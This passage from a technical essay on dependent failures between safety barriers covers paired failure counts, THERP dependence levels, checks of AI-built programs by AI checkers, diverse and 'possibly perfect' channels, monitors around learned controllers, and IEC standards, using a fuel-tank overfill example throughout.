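| | Operator finds the spill | Operator misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detects the spill | 780 | 20 | 800 |
| Camera misses it | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

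The joint failure rate is 30 in 1,000, or 3%. Whether the pair protects the tank well enough depends on this rate, but the rate does not show whether the barriers are individually weak or tend to fail together. Because a count as small as 30 is affected by chance, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.0% to 4.3%.

The operators missed 30 of the 200 spills that the camera missed, or 15%. They missed 5% of all spills and 2.5% of those the camera detected. An analyst who treats the operator as the second layer should use 15%, because using 5% would make the calculated rate of spills missed by both layers a third of the actual rate. If the camera is treated as the second layer instead, the figure is 60%, because the camera missed 30 of the 50 spills that the operators missed.

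One barrier missed 20% of 1,000 spills and another missed 5%. If the barriers were independent, both would miss 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% of the spills, or 10. Both actually missed the same 30, so the ratio of observed to expected joint failures is 3. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a lower one means that each barrier tends to catch spills that the other misses.

The ratio shows how wrong it would be to multiply the barriers' failure rates, but a high ratio does not mean that many hazards get through. In the coding-agent experiment by Ron and colleagues, each of the three programming languages had 419 cases on which at least two programs failed. The ratio was about 17 for Python and 155 for Pascal, because independent failures would have produced 24 overlaps among the Python programs and fewer than three among the Pascal ones. The ratio is also limited by how often each barrier fails. The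 operators missed only 50 spills, so there could be at most 50 joint failures and a ratio of 5. If the camera missed half of all spills, the highest possible ratio would be 2.

The correlation coefficient rescales the covariance according to how much each barrier's results vary:

(0.03 − 0.2 × 0.05) / √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.23

This correlation is halfway between independence and the worst possible case, although it looks weak on a scale from −1 to 1. The camera misses four times as many spills as the operators do, so their misses can never match exactly. In the worst case, where the camera misses every spill that the operators miss, the correlation would be only 0.46. It would be −0.11 if they never missed the same spill.

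*A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data* (2024) gives the general limits of the coefficient, which can reach 1 only if the two failure rates are equal and −1 only if they add up to 100%. The coefficient for two barriers that each fail on a few per cent of demands therefore cannot come near −1, even if they never fail together. Because of such limits, *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) concludes that the coefficient is not a particularly useful measure for events. That seems too harsh for comparing pairs with similar failure rates, but a designer can learn very little from a correlation without knowing those rates.

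The correlation coefficient is undefined if one barrier never failed in the test. Ron and colleagues therefore could not calculate it for 615 of their 761 pairs of programs in different languages. A summary of the correlations for the other 146 pairs leaves out the best programs, which never failed.

### A checker and one builder's errors

The four counts require both barriers to face every demand, which is not possible when one barrier checks the other's work. If one AI system writes control programs and another reviews them, the reviewer has nothing to miss in a program without flaws, so half of the table is empty. Ghanem proposes filling the gap by planting flaws that the first system, the builder, did not produce. The coincident-failure ratio is then

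checker's miss rate on the builder's own errors / checker's miss rate on independently planted errors

Suppose the builder writes 1,000 programs, of which 200 are flawed, and the checker passes 60 of the flawed ones, or 30%. The checker also passes 40 of 400 programs with planted flaws, or 10%. The ratio is 3, so the checker is three times as likely to miss this builder's flaws as planted ones. Multiplying the builder's 20% flaw rate by the checker's 10% miss rate gives an estimate that 2% of all programs are flawed and get through, but the actual share is 6%.

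Ghanem's procedure also includes programs without flaws, which would expose a checker that rejects everything. Testers would compute a separate ratio, with a confidence interval, for each type of flaw, because a checker may be independent of the builder on memory errors but make the same mistakes about access permissions. They would repeat the measurement whenever the builder or the checker changes, and keep the test set secret because an adversary who had seen the set could prepare for it.

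Nobody has yet published results from this procedure. Its weak point is the planted errors. If they are cruder than real ones, every checker will find them more easily, and the ratio will exceed 1 even if the builder and checker share no weakness. Comparing several checkers would help detect this problem. If a checker unrelated to the builder also has a ratio of 3, the builder's errors are probably harder to find than the planted ones. Ghanem's proposed experiment would allow this comparison, because it pairs builders with checkers that use the same model, models from other suppliers or conventional analysis tools.

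### Levels of dependence between human actions

Paired counts are especially scarce for people, because trained operators are seldom observed making two serious errors in a row. Nuclear analysts therefore usually assign a level of dependence by judgement, as part of human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people fail at tasks that safety depends on. One of the most widely used methods, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), has five levels of dependence. In the table, k is the basic error rate, the chance of failing at the second task when the outcome of the first has no effect on it.

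| Dependence | Chance of failing at the second task after failing at the first | If k is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | about 6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | about 15% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | about 50% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

The three middle formulas raise the failure probability 5%, about 14% and 50% of the way from k to certainty. When k is very low, it hardly affects the result. With high dependence, for example, someone who has failed once fails again about half the time, whether k is 1% or 0.001%.

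The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, issued a draft of the THERP handbook in 1980 that shows how much dependence can matter. A technician calibrates three instruments. If each had an independent 1% chance of a wrong setting, all three would be wrong one time in a million. But the technician uses the same test equipment for all three and has a 1% chance of setting it up incorrectly. Half of those mistakes call for small adjustments to the instruments, and in 10% of such cases the technician makes all three without becoming suspicious. The other half call for large adjustments, which the technician makes without question only one time in a thousand. All three settings are therefore wrong with probability

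0.01 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0005

This is one time in 2,000, or about 500 times as often as independence would suggest.

The numbers in this example and the percentages behind the five levels are all expert estimates. The handbook's writers discarded an earlier scheme of roughly 25%, 50% and 75% because even low dependence then gave results too far from independence. They also rejected a logarithmic scale because it made joint errors look unrealistically rare. They called their final choice "interim values", but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades, according to *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026).

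To choose a level of dependence between two human actions, an analyst considers how they are connected. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) describes a version with four factors: whether the same crew performs both actions, whether they are close in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether new cues appear between them. It also advises against estimating the joint probability of several human errors at less than one in 100,000 without a good reason. In a newer NRC method, the analyst considers both what the actions have in common and how the first failure changes the situation for the next action. "The same crew" is hard to define when a person checks an AI, so measuring dependence directly would be a better guide in that case.

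Yang and Park tried to replace the assumed percentages with measured ones. They rearranged the THERP formulas to give the degree of dependence from counts:

degree of dependence = (m − w × k) / (w × (1 − k))

Here w is the number of trials in which the first action failed, and m is the number in which both failed. If the camera counted as the first action, the spill table would give 10.5%, between low and moderate dependence.

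Yang and Park collected data from students starting up a simulated reactor, because professionals rarely made errors on such a simple simulator. For the eight pairs of actions they list, the dependence estimates range from 20% to 100%. Each estimate is based on 12 to 16 trials and only one or two joint failures. Because every listed pair had at least one joint failure, the list may exaggerate the typical dependence.

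The choice of k also affects the estimate. Yang and Park set k at 0.1% because the students' observed error rates might already include the effects of earlier actions. This gave a dependence of 53% for one pair of actions. The students failed at the second action in a third of all trials, and using that rate for k would reduce the estimate to about 30%.

*Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which analysts look for a credible cause that could make several actions fail, such as a misleading procedure, and write a short narrative of how it would do so. EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, developed the method partly because older ones could require analysts to assess tens of thousands of combinations of errors. Analysts can also use the narrative to identify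 a remedy, such as better training or a clearer procedure. In April 2026, reviewers found no fundamental flaw in the method but asked for more documentation of the technical basis for grouping actions.

### Where the data come from

Each way of collecting data on joint failures has its own bias:

| Source | What people do | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Paired trials | Give both barriers the same test demands | The mix of demands may differ from real use |
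| Planted faults | Hide known errors among normal work | Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones |
| Replay | Run a barrier on recorded demands | The people and machines in the recording cannot react to it |
| Blind rereading | Judge old cases again without seeing the first result | It leaves out any influence between the barriers |
| Drills | Stage an emergency | People often expect it, and it may omit confusing signals |
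| Incident records | Count failures in real operation | Successes and near misses may go unrecorded, and rare causes may be missing |

The mix of demands can bias even a very large trial. Ron and colleagues used a million test cases but drew them uniformly from all possible inputs, whereas a real system would meet some inputs far more often than others. The mix also affects how people behave. For example, radiologists flagged more mammograms in a test set where half showed cancer.

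Replay works best when the recorded events would have unfolded the same way with the new barrier present. This is why the safety monitor in the self-driving simulation described earlier could brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. Old mammograms can show which cancers both radiologists and new software miss, but not whether the software would have changed how the radiologists read the images.

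Comparing blind rereading with rereading where the first result is visible can show how much the first reader influences the second. Suppose that second readers working blind miss 30% of the cases the first reader missed, and that similar readers who can see the first result miss 45% of the same cases. The 30% reflects how hard the cases are, and the additional 15 percentage points come from the first reader's influence. Researchers still need later diagnoses or other evidence to find the cases that everyone missed.

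Drills usually make barriers look better than they are. Boeing's simulator tests did this because they left out the misleading alerts that pilots would get from a real sensor fault.

Incident records show which common-cause failures have happened in real operation. A review for the NRC handbook found 341 of them in US reactor data from 1989 to 2021. According to the handbook, however, such data will understate the danger of a design fault that could disable several devices at once but has rarely occurred.

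Estimates of dependence also vary with the years of data they use. In 1998, the shaft packing failed on both motor-driven and steam-driven pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant, although the two types are supposed to provide diversity. The most recent estimates draw mainly on failures from 2006 to 2020, when no such failure affected both types. The Sequoyah event now counts only as part of a broad pool of older failures of all kinds.

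The way people classify incidents can also hide links between failures. Only about 10% of the 341 failures involved similar components at more than one reactor on a site, but this may be an undercount. The database records failures reactor by reactor, so analysts have to infer such links by comparing reports and may overlook some.

### How many demands a test needs

If two barriers fail together once in a thousand demands, the chance of seeing no joint failure in 3,000 demands is

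0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05

A test of about 3,000 representative demands without a joint failure shows, with 95% confidence, that the joint failure rate is below one in a thousand. If one joint failure occurs, the test needs about 4,700 demands to support the same conclusion. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million demands without a joint failure. At the petrol tank described earlier, staff line up the wrong tank about once every four years, so collecting 3,000 real demands of that kind would take about 12,000 years.

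People understandably assume independence without checking it, because the assumption would save most of this work. Fewer than 100 demands without a failure are enough to show that one barrier fails less than 3.2% of the time. If a second barrier meets the same limit and the two are independent, both will fail together on less than about one in a thousand demands.

An analyst can also test the second barrier only on the first one's failures. If the first barrier is known to fail on 2% of demands, it is enough to show that the second misses fewer than 5% of those failures, which requires it to catch 59 in a row. Collecting 59 failures takes about 3,000 ordinary demands, but this takes little effort if the first barrier is an AI that can process an archive overnight. People then have to examine only the 59 cases the AI got wrong, mixed with enough ordinary cases that they do not know what to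 expect.

These calculations assume that the demands are representative and separate. Three thousand video frames from one foggy evening are closer to one demand than to three thousand. An update to either barrier may also make earlier results outdated.

### Shared difficulty or a shared mechanism

The four counts do not reveal why barriers fail together. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 test spills took place in fog:

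| Weather | Spills | Camera misses | Operator misses | Both miss | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 100 | 80 | 35 | 28 | 28 |
| Clear | 900 | 120 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 50 | 30 | 10 |

The barriers fail independently of each other in fog and also in clear weather, so fog accounts for the entire excess. But a shared mechanism could have produced the same totals. Suppose there was no fog, but power cuts shut down the camera and the floodlights during about 26 spills, so neither barrier could detect them. If all other misses were independent, both barriers would again miss about 30 spills.

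The cause of the joint failures affects the choice of remedy, though not whether the pair was good enough in the test. Giving the floodlights their own power supply would prevent most of the joint failures caused by power cuts but none of those caused by fog. For fog, the terminals would need something like a gas detector, or a rule against deliveries in poor visibility. The cause also matters when applying the results to a foggier site.

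Researchers often have no simple label for difficulty, such as "fog", and have to estimate it from the results. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, allowing questions to differ in difficulty greatly reduced the apparent excess correlation between language models, and some correlations became slightly negative. However, this method treats a question as difficult if many of the models being compared get it wrong. If they all learned the same false belief from similar training text, the adjustment mistakes their shared error for difficulty and removes the evidence of a shared cause. An outside measure of difficulty, such as the disagreement among people that Kohli used, avoids this problem.

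Statistical analysis can sometimes rule out one explanation for correlated errors without showing which of the others is correct. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines models' rough estimates of unknown quantities. Separate answers from one model were practically uncorrelated once the average error on each question was subtracted. But the average errors of different models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by methods less sensitive to extreme values.

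Similar training text, how the questions were constructed, and mistakes in the answer key could each have caused this. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions for possible mistakes in the key. Removing those questions changed the models' average error by only 5.3%, so the key was not the main cause, but the other two explanations remain possible.

Changing one suspected cause while keeping the demands the same gives stronger evidence. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the answer options in multiple-choice questions for 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in their errors followed the answer letter rather than the question, so it came from a preference for certain letters, not missing knowledge. The pattern depended on one small model. The terminals could similarly repeat some of the test spills with the floodlights on a separate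 supply.

### When "referred to a person" counts as success

The definition of success can also distort the results. Some tests count a case as safe as soon as an AI system raises an alarm or hands it to a person. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) examines a common scoring rule for monitors that watch image classifiers. The rule counts a case as unsafe only if the classifier is wrong and the monitor stays silent, so any case with an alarm counts as safe, whatever happens next.

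Suppose that an AI misjudges 100 dangerous situations and its monitor refers 80 of them to a person. A test that counts every referral as a success records 20 failures. If the person handles only 60 of the referred cases correctly, the actual number is 40. If nobody is on duty, it is 100, and the test has counted a barrier that does not exist.

In the London breast screening study, the pair with the AI flagged some women whose cancers had been missed, but arbitrators recalled only a quarter of them. Counting every flag as a success would have exaggerated the benefit fourfold.

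Guerin and colleagues want evaluators to state what they assume will happen after an alarm. They propose measuring how much danger the monitor removes, how much remains, and how much useful work its interventions prevent. The amount of danger removed can be negative because an unnecessary intervention, such as a sudden stop in traffic, may cause harm.

If a test counts a person as a barrier, it should record whether someone was available, had enough time and made the right decision. A reviewer who never overrules a machine that makes mistakes is not really checking it. Ghanem suggests comparing the machine's measured error rate with the rate at which reviewers overrule it, and the usual review time with the time available.

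## Technical design that keeps barriers independent

Once measurements show that two barriers fail together and point to a possible cause, designers can try to remove it. Each design change addresses some causes and leaves others, and most cost money, reduce accuracy or produce more false alarms.

### Separate sensors, power and networks

The most direct measure is to give each barrier its own sensor, power supply, network and valve, so that one broken part cannot disable several barriers. When barriers include AI components, designers also have to separate the data feeds and document stores that the models read.

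Separation has to cover the whole path from sensor to action. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, report that Airbus's flight-control systems had apparently never failed critically where they used differently designed software channels. But an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008 because a program with no differently designed backup mishandled false spikes in angle-of-attack data.

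In February 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the fuel pumps sent the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could generate a low-fuel warning, but it did not help because the aircraft's warning computer did not use it unless both fuel-control computers had failed. By the warning computer's criteria, they had not. The crew declared an emergency and landed at Amsterdam.

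Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms, because the fuel-control computers had more sensor data and could measure fuel levels more accurately. Besides requiring extra equipment, then, a separate barrier often has less information to work with. The investigators recommended letting the device trigger the warning regardless of the state of the other computers.

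Separate equipment does not protect against demands that are hard for every barrier. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) propose using at least three learned components that each take different inputs, or each have their own model, training data and developers. They suggest that simultaneous errors in all three might then need no further safety measure, just as the car standard ISO 26262 requires none for three or more independent hardware faults. This works only if the errors are independent, but tests of language models have found questions that dozens of models all got wrong.

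### Barriers that work on different principles

Barriers that work on different principles are less likely to share a design fault or to fail in the same situations. A spring-loaded relief valve on a pressure vessel opens when the pressure overcomes the spring. It needs no electricity, software or data, so a misleading sensor reading that causes a learned pressure controller to make an error does not affect the valve. Some pacemakers similarly have a simple hardware circuit that backs up their more complex software.

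A fixed rule can also serve as an independent barrier beside a learned model. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), the IET, a British engineering institution, expects many AI components to need a rule-based layer that keeps them within safe limits. Yang's tests of layered checks on language models support this approach, because a fixed rule layer and one model check failed almost independently.

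A fixed flow limit can't adjust to how full a tank is, so a limit that is safe for a nearly full tank will needlessly slow deliveries to an empty one. A relief valve can also stick or be too small. If engineers underestimated the worst possible pressure when they designed both the valve and the controller, both may fail at the same time.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, have little doubt that diversity makes systems more reliable overall. But they consider it very difficult to quantify the improvement, or to show that a particular system has improved at all. Adding a second, different barrier is therefore easier to justify than claiming a specific failure rate for the pair.

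### A simple monitor around a complex controller

A safety monitor is useful where a good action is hard to find but a dangerous one is easy to recognise. For example, driving through traffic is complicated, but checking the distance to the car in front takes only a few measurements and some arithmetic. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this kind of monitoring to checking an animal's health by its temperature, breathing and heart rate. The monitor does not need to represent what happens inside the controller, so it can work even if the controller is a learned model that nobody fully understands.

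According to Morikawa and Matsubara, engineers can treat the learned component as not safety-related if the monitor is sufficiently independent. The monitor must then meet the safety level originally required of the learned component, which is much more realistic for a short conventional program than for a learned one.

Choosing what a monitor should check is harder than programming it. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the accidents of modern aircraft, including the 737 MAX, to mistakes in deciding what the systems had to do, not to software that failed to meet its specification. A monitor that checks a component against the component's specification will repeat any mistake in that specification, so Littlewood and Rushby recommend checking the safety of the whole system more directly. On the A340, checking how fuel was distributed among the tanks would have revealed the problem much earlier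 than checking for a low level in the tanks feeding the engines.

A monitor can also cause danger by intervening when it should not. In May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled and began to roll very fast. One of its monitors treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, so it triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as specified, and Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the aircraft probably needed a different design, not a better monitor.

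How well a monitor prevents accidents depends partly on the controller it watches. IET warns that an AI system may place more demands on a safety system. If a new controller gets into danger ten times as often as the old one, a monitor that fails once in 1,000 demands will let through ten times as many accidents. Improving the controller can also lower the monitor's coverage, as happened in the self-driving simulation.

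### A channel simple enough to be perfect

The probability that two complex channels fail together includes a covariance that is very hard to measure. Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid measuring it for pairs in which one channel is extremely simple.

Their argument grew out of work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody could plausibly claim that this software had no faults, so the requirement was that the system fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired, needs no software and does much less, so it might be simple enough to have no design faults.

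Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect". Perfect means that no fault in its design will ever cause a dangerous failure, however long it operates. They leave out breakdowns of individual parts, which engineers can estimate separately. Let P_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and Q_B the probability that the simple channel B is not perfect. The reasoning has three steps:

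1. The pair fails only if A and B fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the pair's failure probability is at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B's imperfection is a property of its design and does not vary between demands. A failure of A may mean that the demand was hard, but if P_A and Q_B are known, it does not change the probability that B contains a fault. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

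P(both fail) ≤ P_A × Q_B

The calculation no longer includes the covariance, but it assumes the worst case for an imperfect B, which is that B fails whenever A does. The true figure may well be lower.

This also helps if A is an AI system that its supplier keeps updating. An update changes P_A, which engineers can measure again, but it cannot put a fault into B. The same is true when the mix of demands changes. The calculation does not rely on B's coverage, so it stays valid even if B would catch a smaller share of the new version's failures.

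Both channels may still share a mistaken requirement or a part. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a probability C for all such common causes. With figures they consider plausible and cautious, the result is

C + P_A × Q_B = 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002

The pair then fails at most once in 50,000 demands. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about 150,000 representative demands without a failure. They need only about 3,000 to show that A fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and the rest of the evidence comes from analysis of B's design.

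Half of the 0.00002 comes from common causes. If better engineering reduced both P_A and Q_B to one in 10,000, their product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000. Further improvements to either channel would barely reduce the total unless the assessors could also justify a lower value for C.

The weakest part of the argument is the value of Q_B, because it expresses how confident assessors are in a design and they cannot obtain it by counting failures. A mathematical proof that the program meets its specification helps, but the specification may be wrong. Successful tests provide only limited evidence. In a follow-up to this argument, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) point out that a channel may pass every test either because it is perfect or because it fails extremely rarely. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, even an endless run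 of successes does not raise the probability that the channel is perfect.

Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability below some tiny value e. A reactor protection system might face two demands a year for 50 years. If e is one in 10,000, a quasi-perfect channel has about a 99% chance of getting through all 100 without a failure. With Q_B now the probability that B is not even quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

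P(both fail) ≤ e × (1 − Q_B) + P_A × Q_B

With the earlier values of P_A and Q_B, this gives a bound of about 0.00011 before accounting for common causes, compared with 0.00001 for the claim of possible perfection. The weaker claim is easier to support by testing, but in this example it makes the bound eleven times as high.

A learned model could serve as channel A, but it is not currently a credible channel B. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers do not understand in detail how such models work and have to rely on testing their outputs, which gives very little confidence in a model used as channel B.

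### The order of judgement

When a person is one of the barriers, seeing the machine's output can make the two fail together. If the person records a judgement before seeing the output, the machine can't influence that first judgement. The site also gets separate human and machine results for every case, which it needs to count joint failures.

A person who records a judgement first may still switch to a wrong recommendation after seeing it, as some participants did in the West Point experiment. A site can reduce this risk by requiring a second opinion before anyone withdraws a recorded alarm. Recording a judgement first also takes time, which people may not have in an emergency, and it gives up the benefit of letting the machine direct the person's attention, as the machine did in the MASAI trial.

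A less demanding option is to withhold the machine's output on a random sample of cases. The site can reveal the output as soon as the person has recorded a judgement, so the sample adds time but reduces protection only slightly. The screen must make clear that the output is missing, or people may assume the machine found no problem.

Because of that warning, people know they are working alone and may look more carefully. The results therefore measure what they can still do unaided, not how well they check when the machine seems to have found nothing. The sample may also be too small. If 100 of a site's 20,000 yearly cases are dangerous, withholding the output on one case in ten would put only about ten dangerous cases in the sample each year. A site with so few would have to add planted cases.

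### Rules for disagreement

Designers also have to decide what happens when two barriers disagree. In the earlier example of 1,000 test spills at the fuel terminals, the camera missed 200 and the operators missed 50, including 30 that both missed. Suppose that in 1,000 checks without a spill, the camera raises 60 false alarms and the operators raise 20, including five checks in which both do.

The terminals could stop the transfer if either reports a spill, or only if both do. Alternatively, a supervisor could decide when only one terminal reports a spill. Suppose that, in these cases, the supervisor confirms 80% of real spills and rejects 90% of false alarms.

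| Rule | Spills missed, out of 1,000 | False alarms, in 1,000 checks without a spill |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 200 | 60 |
| Operators alone | 50 | 20 |
| Either one stops the transfer | 30 | 75 |
| Both must agree | 220 | 5 |
| Supervisor decides disputes | 68 | 12 |

Requiring agreement nearly eliminates false alarms, but it misses more spills than the camera alone. Having a supervisor settle disputes is a compromise, though in this example it still misses more spills than the operators would by themselves. To do as well as the operators, the supervisor could wrongly dismiss at most 20 of the 190 disputed spills, or about 11%. Arbitrators in the London breast screening study wrongly dismissed a much larger share of the additional cancers that the AI had flagged.

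The best rule depends on how rare the danger is and on the consequences of stopping. With 10,000 ordinary checks for every real spill, the terminals would get 750 false alarms per spill if either barrier can stop the transfer, 120 with the supervisor, and 50 if both barriers must agree. Letting either barrier act makes sense if stopping is safe and causes little disruption. If stopping is itself dangerous, as it can be on a motorway, designers may need a gentler first response, such as slowing down.

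If either barrier can stop the transfer, assuming independence makes the pair look three times as good as it is, as calculated earlier. If both must agree to stop it, the same assumption makes the pair look slightly worse than it is, predicting 240 missed spills when the actual number is 220. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves the general result for two components: when failures tend to coincide, assuming independence is too optimistic if one working component is enough and too pessimistic if both have to work. With a majority vote among three components, the individual failure rates and the correlation between each pair are not enough to calculate how often the vote fails.

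### Testing all the barriers after a change

Retesting only the component that changed can miss a new dependence. In the Norwegian mammography study, for example, a software update barely changed the number of cancers that the software and the radiologists both missed.

The IET recommends analysing the effects of every change to a model and automatically rerunning the original tests. With conventional software, engineers can often trace which functions a change affects and test only those. Morikawa and Matsubara argue that engineers cannot trace the effects of retraining a learned model in enough detail to do this. Engineers therefore need to validate the whole system again after any retraining.

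Part of that work takes little effort if the site has kept its records. Suppose an update to the camera software at the fuel terminals reduces its misses from 200 to 120 on recordings of the same test spills. The operators judged those spills without seeing the camera's output, so staff can look up how many of the 120 the operators also missed. If that number is still 30, the update has added no protection where either barrier alone can stop the transfer.

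Old records cannot show how operators will react to the new version. To find out, the terminals would have to stage some new spills with all the barriers working together, concentrating on cases where the old and new versions give different results. These trials are the expensive part, and frequent updates add to the expense. A site that cannot afford to repeat them should update less often.

### What the standards require

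The current edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, is the second, published in 2010. According to Morikawa and Matsubara, it requires "sufficient independence" between a learned component and the monitor that guards it, so designers must look for common-cause and cascading failures between the two and remove their causes.

The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition of IEC 61508. The new text of Part 2, which covers hardware and complete systems, introduces requirements on common-cause failures. IEC registered the final draft of this part for formal approval in May 2026, and voting closed on 13 November.

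The draft of Part 1 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) adds minimum levels of independence for the people who verify, validate and assess a system. It also bars designers from claiming that a single safety system that acts on demand will fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Rushby used the same value for common causes. IEC's draft of Part 3 includes guidance on keeping programs that share a computer from interfering with each other, such as when one overwrites another's memory.

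The drafts deal with AI mainly by referring to other documents. Part 1 divides AI software into classes according to how well engineers can justify its safety. It applies to class I, where existing methods are adequate. It applies to class II only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440, which contains additional requirements. It does not cover class III software, though the hardware that runs such software can still meet a safety level.

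The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI inside a safety function, AI that controls equipment protected by conventional safety functions, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. Independence is easiest to defend in the second case, because the protection can stay outside the AI. A specification, TS 22440, turns the report into preliminary requirements. IET reported in 2024 that ISO and IEC planned to publish the specification in 2026.

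Process plants such as fuel terminals use a related standard, IEC 61511. Part 1, published in 2016 and amended in 2017, is still included in the collection issued in February (IEC, 2026). It covers how designers divide safety functions between the automatic safety system and other layers, including the ordinary control system (IEC, 2016). Designers must assess whether common-cause and dependent failures between layers are rare enough for the protection they claim. Unless the ordinary control system itself meets the standard, they may credit a layer within it with reducing the risk by no more than a factor of ten.

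Words such as "sufficient" leave much to the analyst's judgement. The beta-factor checklist in IEC 61508 helps with shared causes of hardware failure, but it was not designed for cases where a learned model and an operator both misjudge the same unusual delivery.

### A tank with one AI system

If one AI system filters the petrol tank's alarms, advises the control-room operator and plans maintenance, its errors can affect the automatic trip as well as the alarm and the operator's response to it. The field check is not a separate layer here, because it relies on the same trip.

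This example uses invented numbers to show what the measures could achieve. Without AI, the alarm and operator fail on 10% of demands, and the trip also fails on 10%. On most demands, the AI helps the operator, cutting failures to 5%. But on one demand in twenty, it misjudges the filling time and holds back the high-level alarm, so the operator does nothing. The AI has also doubled the interval between tests of the trip, which roughly doubles the trip's failure probability.

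| Arrangement | Alarm and operator fail | Trip fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| AI controls the alarm and the test dates | 9.75% | 20% | about 2% |
| AI advises but controls neither | 7.25% | 10% | about 0.7% |

The second row doubles the number of overfills, although the alarm and operator do slightly better than before. A site that judged the AI only by its results in the control room would approve of it. In the last row, the alarm always sounds, and the calculation assumes that the operator still follows the AI's bad advice half the time. The same AI now makes the tank safer than it was without any. (All three rows assume that the two layers otherwise fail independently.)

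To reach the last row, the site would connect the high-level alarm directly to the control-room panel. The AI could rank or group less important alarms but not suppress this one, so the operator would hear more false alarms. The trip would keep its own level switch, power supply and valve, and the AI would have no network connection that let it change the trip's settings. The AI could bring a test of the trip forward but never postpone it beyond a fixed date.

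It matters most before the delivery that operators form their own judgement before seeing the AI's. The operator would calculate the filling time from the tank's free space and the ship's pumping rate, and record it before seeing the AI's forecast. If the two differed greatly, the delivery would not start until someone had explained why. This delay would cause little disruption because the ship's pumps would not yet be running. Once the high-level alarm sounds, there is no time for a comparison, so the operator would close the valve first and consult the AI afterwards.

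After each update, the site would replay recorded deliveries through the new version and stage a few exercises in which the AI gives wrong advice. The exercises should include ships that pump unusually fast, since the forecast, the operator and the field check all have trouble with those.

A ship that pumps petrol fast enough could also defeat the trip. Engineers chose the height of its level switch by assuming a maximum flow, and if petrol arrives faster than that, the tank can overflow while the valve is still closing. Separating the AI from the trip does not help, because the mistake is in the assumed maximum flow. A narrow section in the filling pipe would limit the flow, but it would also slow every ship's delivery.

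## Organisation, oversight and rules that keep barriers independent

Even when each barrier at a fuel terminal has its own sensor, valve and power supply, the same managers usually pay for all the barriers, and the same few people test them and write the instructions. One decision by these managers or staff can weaken several barriers without breaking any equipment.

### One decision, several weaker barriers

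Suppose that three barriers each fail on 10% of demands. A budget cut then leaves fewer people to test equipment and walk the rounds, and each barrier fails on 20%. Even if the barriers still fail independently, the probability that all three fail rises eightfold, from 0.1% to 0.8%. Someone who assesses each barrier separately would see only that its failure rate has doubled.

A performance target can weaken several barriers at once. If a terminal rewards fast unloading, the control-room operator has a reason to let the tank level run high, and the technician has a reason to postpone a test of the safety trip that would delay a ship. A maintenance team may repeat the same mistake on every device it services. A supplier that goes out of business can leave several devices without updates.

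Procedures written by AI can also cause several barriers to fail together. Suppose an AI writes the instructions for calibrating the gauge, testing the trip and checking the level by hand, and uses the wrong reference point for height in all three. Every barrier will act too late, even if the staff follow the instructions perfectly.

One staffing decision can weaken several barriers at once. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered stronger security at nuclear plants. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) cites interviews with guards and other evidence that some plants responded by overworking their guards, hiring in a hurry and holding down pay. Tired guards are less alert, and hurried hiring can mean less training and weaker background checks. This response could therefore weaken the patrols, the armed defence and the screening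 meant to keep attackers out of the guard force. The evidence concerns strain on these defences rather than successful attacks.

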